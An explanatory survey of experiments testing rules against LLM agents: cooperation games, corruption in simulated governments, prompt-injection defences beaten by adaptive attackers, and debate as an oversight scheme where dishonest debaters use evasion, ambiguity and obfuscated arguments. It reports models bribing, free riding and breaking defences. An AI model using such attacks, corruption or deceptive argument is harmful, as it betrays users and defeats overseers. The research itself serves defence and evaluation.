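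| Model size | No punishment | Punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Here it raised them at no size.

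One reason may be that some of the models punished the wrong players. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who contributed more also received more punishment. The largest model aimed its punishment at low contributors, but its contributions still didn't rise. Another reason may be that the models adjusted little to earlier rounds. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. Being punished in one round also barely predicted whether a model would punish in the next, so there was no sign of retaliation.

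Teo blames the lower contributions on the cost of punishment, because calling the points "fees" or "deductions" had no consistent effect. But the wording mattered a lot for some models. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 5.92 tokens under one label and 10.70 under another, a bigger gap than punishment produced. The program that read the models' answers also recorded unreadable ones as zero points, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

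Adding a retaliation stage to this game would probably do little damage because, as in Valencia, there would be little for retaliation to undo. That would not mean retaliation is harmless among people or among models that respond to punishment.

### A choice between two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents could escape punishment by changing groups. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

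Agents in the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens. Each token bought either a reward worth 1 to another member or a punishment that cost the member 3. An agent that contributed g to a group of n members, whose contributions added up to G, therefore earned

(20 − g) + 1.6G/n + 20 − tokens spent + rewards received − 3 × punishments received

The last three terms are zero in the group without sanctions. The reported payoffs imply that its members also kept the second 20 tokens. Each agent earns 52 if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. An agent can guarantee itself at least 40 by joining the group without sanctions and contributing nothing. In the sanctioning group, its payoff can fall below zero.

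The experiment follows one that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Many of their subjects avoided sanctions at first, but by the final periods 92.9% had joined the sanctioning group. Contributions averaged 18.3 tokens. The models, which had no instructions about what to aim for, varied a lot more:

| Model | Average contribution | Share choosing sanctions | Share contributing 5 or less | Average earnings |
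|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.49 |
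| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.83 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in the first round, contributed 10 tokens and was punished so heavily that it ended the round with about −11. It then moved to the other group and contributed nothing, explaining that free riding there carried no penalty. An o1-preview agent kept switching groups. It left the sanctioning group for the guaranteed 40 tokens, then returned after noticing that agents who rewarded each other were earning more. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' example of o3-mini on medium, every agent joined the sanctioning group and contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds.

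As in the Melbourne experiment, contributions alone don't show how well the agents did. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to average earnings, so the o3-mini agents on high reasoning, which contributed 12.57, should have earned about 47.5. They earned 36.95, less than if nobody had contributed. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so punishment must account for most of the shortfall of about 10.

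Letting agents choose their group also creates an incentive that the ordinary game lacks. An agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 for each token it contributes, so it earns 52 by contributing everything, as much as it would under full cooperation. One o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14. With two or more members, each token returns 0.8 or less to its contributor, so an agent again earns more by free riding.

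The experiment had no version in which agents had to stay in the sanctioning group, so we can't tell whether o1-mini contributed little because it could leave or would have done so anyway. In one check, where punishment cost its target only 1 token, o1-mini chose the sanctioning group 35% of the time and contributed 6.14 tokens. This weakly suggests that being able to leave mattered, but the check was a single run and the difference from the main result is small. The experiment shows that some models use an exit, but not how much this harms the group.

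### Contracts that nobody can break

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did include a control. The researchers tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game called the traveller's dilemma. In all four games, each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate. The models were GPT-4o and five newer ones: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every combination of the others.

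Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always acted selfishly, including those without reasoning. Reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain the free riding in the earlier experiment, though the instruction to maximise points may have made all the models more selfish. The games then came with one of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. Only the players themselves can punish a defector, by refusing to cooperate later.
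- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners every round and see how each has behaved. In a fuller version they also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved.
- **Mediation.** Agents propose rules for a mediator and vote on them. Each agent can then let the mediator choose its action, which depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts.** Agents propose and vote on payments that depend on what each player does. They can reject the winning contract, but if they accept it, the program makes the payments.

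In the table, 0 is what agents earn if everyone is selfish and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows average earnings after a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Six models in equal numbers | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
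| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation did best, and they are also the mechanisms that the program enforces. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much enforcement can matter. In CoopEval's version, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 to the cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of nothing, so cooperation is best whatever the other player does.

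Suppose defectors can sometimes avoid paying, so that the payment goes through with probability p. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2p on average, so cooperating is the better choice only if p is above one half. As with the fines on firms, a larger payment could make up for weaker enforcement. CoopEval always sets p to 1 and gives agents no way to avoid paying, so the high score for contracts depends on the assumption of perfect enforcement.

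The agents could opt out of a mechanism by rejecting the contract or choosing their own action instead of using the mediator. They could not leave the game, refuse a partner with a bad record, escape their own record by taking a new name, bribe the mediator or make a private side deal. Most of these omissions make the mechanisms look better, but letting agents refuse bad partners might have helped the reputation mechanism.

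The switching process doesn't make up for the missing moves, because it can make one of the six models more common but cannot produce a new agent built to find loopholes. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post about the project, Tewolde adds that the ranking applies to these particular implementations, and that work on deceptive opponents and on collusion against third parties is still under way. Collusion is a particular concern because a contract that rewards two agents for cooperating could serve a cartel just as well.

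### Laws that expel a member

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets agents write their own laws. Five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. The remaining fish double after each round, up to the lake's capacity.

After fishing and discussion, any agent can propose a law as a short computer program. The law can limit catches, set fines, move savings or expel a member. Software tests the law on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

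Rehm compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk, using eight models and 40 runs per condition. A run succeeded if the group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round, once capacity settles (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
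| Too small | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the plentiful lake was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. In the smallest lake, expelling one agent in time would have brought demand down to exactly 28. Agents often proposed expulsions but usually voted them down. The 2.5% comes from a single run, in which the group passed a law expelling four of its five members, including the law's author. That run counts as a success because expulsion does not count as starvation.

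This measure of success also hides a difference between two changes that helped in the smallest lake. Letting the models reason at length raised success to 27.5%, and so did giving the group a reserve of 100 units. All eleven successful groups that reasoned at length had expelled members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five members.

Rehm's control removed every kind of law, and no version allowed laws but not expulsion. So the experiment can't show whether the power to expel helped the groups, or whether the threat of expulsion changed how much anyone fished.

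Agents' willingness to expel one another depended heavily on how the software presented the expulsion. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and asked models to vote on slightly different versions of it. When the law expelled someone immediately and the preview named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When the law expelled someone only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effect, 55% were in favour. Two-thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so most knew what the law would do. Adding a line that named the future victim lowered approval to 33%.

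The instructions mattered even more. In the smallest lake, 34% of votes favoured a law that expelled the voter. This rose to 91% when the prompt mentioned a duty to the community and fell to 2.5% when agents were told to act in their own interest. So if a tester adds an expulsion rule and agents reject it, the ballot and the prompt may explain the result more than expulsion itself does.

The agents have fewer ways to evade the rules than real people would. The software removes an expelled agent, whereas an expelled fisherman might keep fishing at night. Agents can exceed a catch limit, but they can't hide the extra fish, and by default the software confiscates all of it.

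### Private messages and money in a simulated government

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) studied agents that could bribe each other. Between 21 and 28 agents played government bodies such as the treasury, parliament and courts, in three settings labelled communist, socialist and US federal. In the baseline they could send private messages and transfer money. Another model scored short segments of the transcripts for corruption. The table shows the share of runs with at least one segment that counted as "core corruption", such as bribery, extortion or theft.

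| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, except where the rates reach 100%, the structure of government matters more than the choice of model. The evidence is weak, because each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, and the 30% for GPT-5 mini has a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%. The worst setting also depends on the model, since GPT-5 mini did worst in the communist setting and Claude in the federal one.

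One corrupt segment is enough for a whole run to count as corrupt, which makes the judge's mistakes more serious. In a check against human readers on 200 segments, 82% of the segments that the judge flagged were really corrupt, and the judge found 74% of the corrupt ones. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low, which may be true of segments but may not be true of runs. The study covers 28,112 segments, or roughly 156 for each of the 180 runs in the main results. If the judge wrongly flagged just one clean segment in 500, and its mistakes were independent, about 27% of honest runs would count as corrupt. Settings with more agents or longer transcripts would also look worse.

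The researchers planned versions without private messages and without transfers but report no results for them, so we can't tell from the study how much corruption these channels caused. Some of the judge's categories, such as favouritism and falsifying records, need neither a secret message nor a payment. The study also measures whether corruption occurred, not how well the governments did their jobs, so even results from those versions would not show how much a test without bribery overstates a government's performance.

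## Language-model defences tested against fixed and adaptive attackers

Studies of simulated governments and fishing villages rarely test the same rules both with and without evasion, collusion or exit. Security researchers make this kind of comparison more often, because they can test one defence against attackers with few options and then against attackers with many. The two main threats to language models that concern them are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. For example, an attacker might send an email containing instructions to forward private messages, and an AI assistant might obey them when its owner asks for a summary of the inbox.

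### Replaying a list and responding to the defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay a list of known attacks and count how many succeed. If the defence blocks one, the test moves on to the next, whereas a real attacker would try to work out why it failed. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and uses the result of each attempt to change the next. Replaying a list is therefore a restricted game that omits the attacker's response to the defence. If we measure a defence by the share of attacks it stops, the test overstates that share by the success rate of adaptive attackers minus the success rate of the listed attacks.

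Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had already broken published image-classifier defences that had looked strong against weaker attacks.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Without a defence, plain injected instructions worked 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% of the time against the Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. But when the researchers designed an attack for each defence, every attack succeeded more than half the time.

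These attacks were both stronger in general and better suited to the defence. We can separate the two effects for a couple of defences, because Zhan and colleagues also tried strong attacks they had developed without regard to any defence.

| Defence | Agent | Strong attack that ignores the defence | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out odd-looking text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
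| Filtering out odd-looking text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording incoming text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording incoming text | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Attacks designed for the defence succeeded 26 to 52 percentage points more often than fixed attacks. But the attackers had complete access to the models and defences, which outsiders rarely have with a commercial product.

### Twelve published defences

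In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12, although the designers of most of the defences had reported rates close to zero.

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use separate software to detect attacks, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. All four approaches did badly against adaptive attackers. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers failed every time. MELON, which relies on a secret, failed in 76% of cases with one model when the automated attacker knew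 nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

The researchers tested seven of the defences with a fixed attack and an adaptive search, using cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email, travel bookings and chat messages. The search could make up to 800 attempts per case. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against two of the four models tested.

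| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

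The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A tester who used only that attack would have given every defence a perfect score, although the defences had contributed nothing to it. The adaptive search revealed differences between the defences, and showed that Spotlighting, which marks off sections of the prompt to indicate which ones the model should trust, helped GPT-5 Mini quite a lot but Gemini hardly at all. Nasr and colleagues think the search would defeat GPT-5 Mini too if it had a larger budget.

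PIGuard, a detector, held up best overall. But with PIGuard, the agent using Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Testing with a fixed attack can greatly exaggerate how safe a system is and still give a fair idea of how much a defence helps. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate against Gemini by 30 points when the attack was fixed and by 29 points when it was adaptive. Fixed attacks don't always give such a close estimate, however. MELON's benefit shrank from 30 points to 11 when the attack was adaptive.

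The study left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen cases. Such defences remove options from real attackers, much as a clock auction does from bidders. They only suit some tasks, though, because an agent often can't tell what it needs to do until it has read the untrusted text, such as an email.

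### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Every challenge was defeated by at least one participant. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants beat all of them and the search beat 69%.

This comparison favours the human participants, because a scenario counted as beaten if any of up to several hundred participants succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the human advantage may have come as much from the number of independent attackers as from human creativity.

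An adaptive search can also miss attacks that a fixed list would have caught. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight defences at Google DeepMind with three automated attack methods. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the undefended model did better than attacks developed against the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model safer. A tester who ran only the adaptive search would have overstated how well those defences worked.

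### One round or fifteen

In the experiments described so far, the adaptive and fixed attackers often used different methods. The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) allows a cleaner comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in every combination across 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defender drafts replies to support tickets and the attacker writes one of the tickets. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier answers, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous one.

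The researchers can score the same battles as if they had ended sooner, keeping the scenarios, attackers, defenders and scoring method fixed. Counting only the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of battles, depending on the defender. Jain and colleagues' revised data, which the table uses, give 7.9% to 16.8% for all 15 rounds. The earlier conference abstract gives 8.3% to 19.0%.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
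|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at the end, so a longer test would probably have found more successes.

Fifteen rounds also give the attacker fifteen tries, which might help even an attacker that learns nothing. To check this, the researchers ran three of the scenarios with attackers that had fifteen tries but couldn't see their earlier attempts or the defender's answers. These attackers won none of their 36 battles, while attackers that could see both won 13 of 36. With so few battles, the true success rate without this information could be as high as 10%, but repeated tries alone don't seem to explain the other attackers' wins.

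Jain and colleagues then replayed 62 successful attack sequences without letting the attacker change them. The sequences worked 67% of the time against the model they had beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other two. A model can therefore do well against a fixed list of attacks simply because they were developed against a different model.

As attackers, Claude won 17% of its battles and GPT-5.4 won 5%, so all three defenders would have looked safer if GPT-5.4 had been the only attacker.

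According to the conference abstract, the three attackers together found up to 2.4 times (revised to 2.2) as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using several attackers, because the three together fought three times as many battles as one, and attacks count as distinct even if only their wording differs. In the revised data, the combined total is the sum of what each attacker found.

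The gain is smaller if we count the scenarios in which a defender lost at least once. With Claude as the only attacker, Gemini lost in 9 scenarios, and adding the other two attackers raised this to 12. The number rose from 8 to 9 for GPT-5.4 and stayed at 7 for Claude as defender.

The benchmark's defenders also can't remember earlier rounds, which makes the models look worse. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, defenders with this memory lost 31% of their battles, compared with 57% for those without it. But real attackers can often start a new conversation, so a defender without memory is realistic in many cases.

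### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. In their view, a defence that fails after a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary processors isn't secure.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that real attackers have limited budgets and look for attacks that are worth the money. One model might write a defamatory article at the first request, while another refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries scores both as complete failures. It also leaves out exit, the possibility that a real attacker gives up and goes elsewhere.

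*TRACE* (2026) gives a simple formula for the cost:

cost per success = average amount spent per target / success rate

Suppose an attacker spends an average of $2 per target and succeeds 4% of the time. Each success costs $50, which is worth paying to steal $1,000 but not $20. Halving the success rate doubles the cost per success. A defence can therefore deter an attacker without stopping every attack, just as a fine can deter a cartel that might not be caught.

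The contest gives some idea of how many more attempts human attackers need when a defence is in place. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON, so attackers needed about 250 submissions per success instead of 9. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, more submissions succeeded with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Each comparison covers a single task, and the participants varied in skill.

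MELON did much less to slow the automated search. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 attempts to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard, the defence that slowed it most. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini model. An attacker can send the same message to many people, so even if a defence made the attack ten times as expensive to develop, sending it to ten thousand people would bring the development cost to less than a cent per person.

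Measuring attacks by the computation they need, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do, can also mislead. One attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model takes roughly 14 times as much computation to run, so most of the increase reflects its size rather than its resistance to the attack.

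Comparing two models of the same size is more informative. With a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, one attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, and the attacker needed 43% more computation to succeed half of the time. But another attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Whether safety training seemed to help therefore depended on which attack the tester tried.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, for some models and types of harm, testers found no reusable jailbreak and estimated with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one. But the estimate assumes that the attacker works through a given pool of candidate attacks. Someone who thinks of a new kind of attack might pay much less, so a cost estimate can make a defence look stronger than it is, for the same reason that a test against a fixed list of attacks can.

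### Layers, and defences tested adaptively from the start

A weak defence might still be useful as one layer of several. If three layers each let through half of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in eight gets past all three. But an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that every layer misses, so the true figure could be much closer to a half. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, though they accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. Shi and colleagues favour defences at every layer. They also note that the public version of Gemini has safeguards their tests lacked, so the attack success rates they measured may overstate the risk to users.

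Most published results still come from fixed sets of attacks, according to *AutoPI* (2026). One reason is that adaptive testing takes more work. *AutoDojo* (2026) aims to reduce that work and make the tests repeatable by using a language model to improve attacks within a small budget. On GPT-4o mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones.

Some defences were tested against adaptive attackers from the start. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, adaptive attackers' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. More than half of the improvement came from two scenarios in which attackers had falsely claimed authority, where their success rate fell from 26% to zero. In a scenario about leaking a secret, the added paragraph made no difference.

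They also report on an open competition in which teams wrote attacking and defending programs around the same small model. Attackers won 30% of battles against the baseline defender. The best defence without serious technical failures cut this to 8.5%, and that team's programs still gave helpful answers to nearly all harmless questions.

Progent uses software outside the model to check each of an agent's actions against a policy before the agent can carry it out, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Progent's designers tested it against adaptive attacks, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an independent test in which standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%. The adaptive test used a single hand-made template, so a stronger attacker might do better. Tests on more realistic tasks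 have also found problems with how Progent sets its policies and how much legitimate activity it blocks.

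## Debate as an oversight scheme, and the arguments its first rules did not foresee

The defences in the previous section faced an adaptive attacker only when somebody tested them. Debate is a scheme for checking the answers of AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and it makes an opponent part of the mechanism. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict is the reward that trains them both. The designers hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy. When people took the dishonest side in trials, they found tactics that the rules didn't address, and one of these has been much harder to counter than the others.

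### Why honesty should win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as an oversight scheme. In this zero-sum game, two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of these points, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other's case.

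Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues considered that a question for experiments, but they proved a version of it for ideal debaters. Suppose Alice lies about how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, so Bob picks a half with a false count and asks her to split it again. After about 20 steps, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

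Bob has to know at every step which half contains the lie. The proof assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, and the informal argument assumes both use "the best arguments available". A real debater may know an answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows how much a dishonest debater's options can matter. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier that received no other input. One program argued for the true digit and the other tried to mislead the judge. In one version the dishonest program had to name a false digit at the start, while in the other it could wait to see which wrong answer was easiest to suggest.

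| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar uncommitted | Honest side wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer at the start, instead of letting it adapt, raised the honest side's success rate by 15 to 26 percentage points. Part of that gain came from the judge having to choose between only two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues consider the committed version closer to real debate, in which both sides state their answers first. That is reasonable as long as the rules can hold debaters to what they said, which proved difficult when the debaters were people.

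### People on the dishonest side

*Writeup* describes trials that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the right answer, and a dishonest one defended a worse answer with any tactic they could think of. The team wanted judges without physics expertise to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

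The first debates were free exchanges of short texts, and they didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters evaded questions by pretending not to understand, complaining that a question was badly specified, or asking one of their own and steering the discussion back to their most persuasive point. The judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

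The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each debater set out an argument as a few separate claims, and the other raised objections. The next round dealt with a single disputed claim, so a debater could no longer change the subject. Whoever won the last round won the whole debate.

This made a second tactic more important. Debaters had 250 characters for an argument, too few to define unfamiliar concepts precisely, so the dishonest side could use a phrase with two meanings and choose between them later. In one debate about an iceberg containing air and floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would, but no such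 increase occurs. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could adopt the meaning that made that step true.

The new rule was cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a claim, so the copy didn't know how the debate had gone since. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step about spilling. If it says ice and air, he attacks the step about displacement. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Unlike an AI system, a person can't easily be copied, so human debaters had to approximate the rule, for example by going back to an earlier round when an answer surprised the other side. The team found that cross-examination seemed to help in practice.

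Dividing the debate into rounds was a repair to the rules, but it also opened a new loophole, just as letting the price fall after an overshoot did in the laboratory auctions. If chance decides which side chooses the claim for the next round, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches anything the judge can settle. In a later report, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy, which is to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next claim.

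The trials showed which tactics people found but not how often each one worked. The team had dropped statistical comparisons to revise the rules faster, and it relied mostly on its own members and a few contractors. Outsiders with more time or a prize to win might have found other tactics.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, both jets would travel equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used a standard principle of fluid mechanics to argue that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she couldn't find the mistake in that argument.

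Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It contains a flaw that neither debater can find, though both may know it is there. In their example from cryptography, a computer can quickly prove that a certain huge number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that the number is prime picks a suitable number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about factors that nobody knows how to find.

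They also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion F. The debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new statement whose truth is also uncertain, and the argument grows to four claims, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

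A rule can prevent evasion and ambiguity because the honest debater knows what is wrong and only needs a way to show the judge. But a right to ask questions doesn't help a debater who doesn't know what to ask about. The judge can't simply reject long arguments either, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of the physics puzzles, they had around 30 claims before they were halfway through. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much. If an argument depends on a hundred independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge can be only 37% sure of the conclusion.

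So a judge who accepts any argument that nobody can refute will believe some liars, but demanding more would mean disbelieving some honest experts. The original theory included the liar's move, but the move looked harmless because the theory gave the honest debater the ability to find any flaw that exists, which real debaters lack.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also accepted that a judge might recognize the dishonest argument in the cryptographic example because it looks so unlike the honest one.

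### Language models with less room to lie

Experiments with language models have mostly given the dishonest side fewer options. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models defend different answers to a question about a passage that only the models could read. With debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate.

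The hidden passage stands in for an AI system's superior knowledge. It also helps the honest debater, who can often win by quoting the right sentence. And since both debaters can read the whole text, there are probably few flaws that neither can find. Another study from 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues, included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate helped less on these problems, and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer without a debate.

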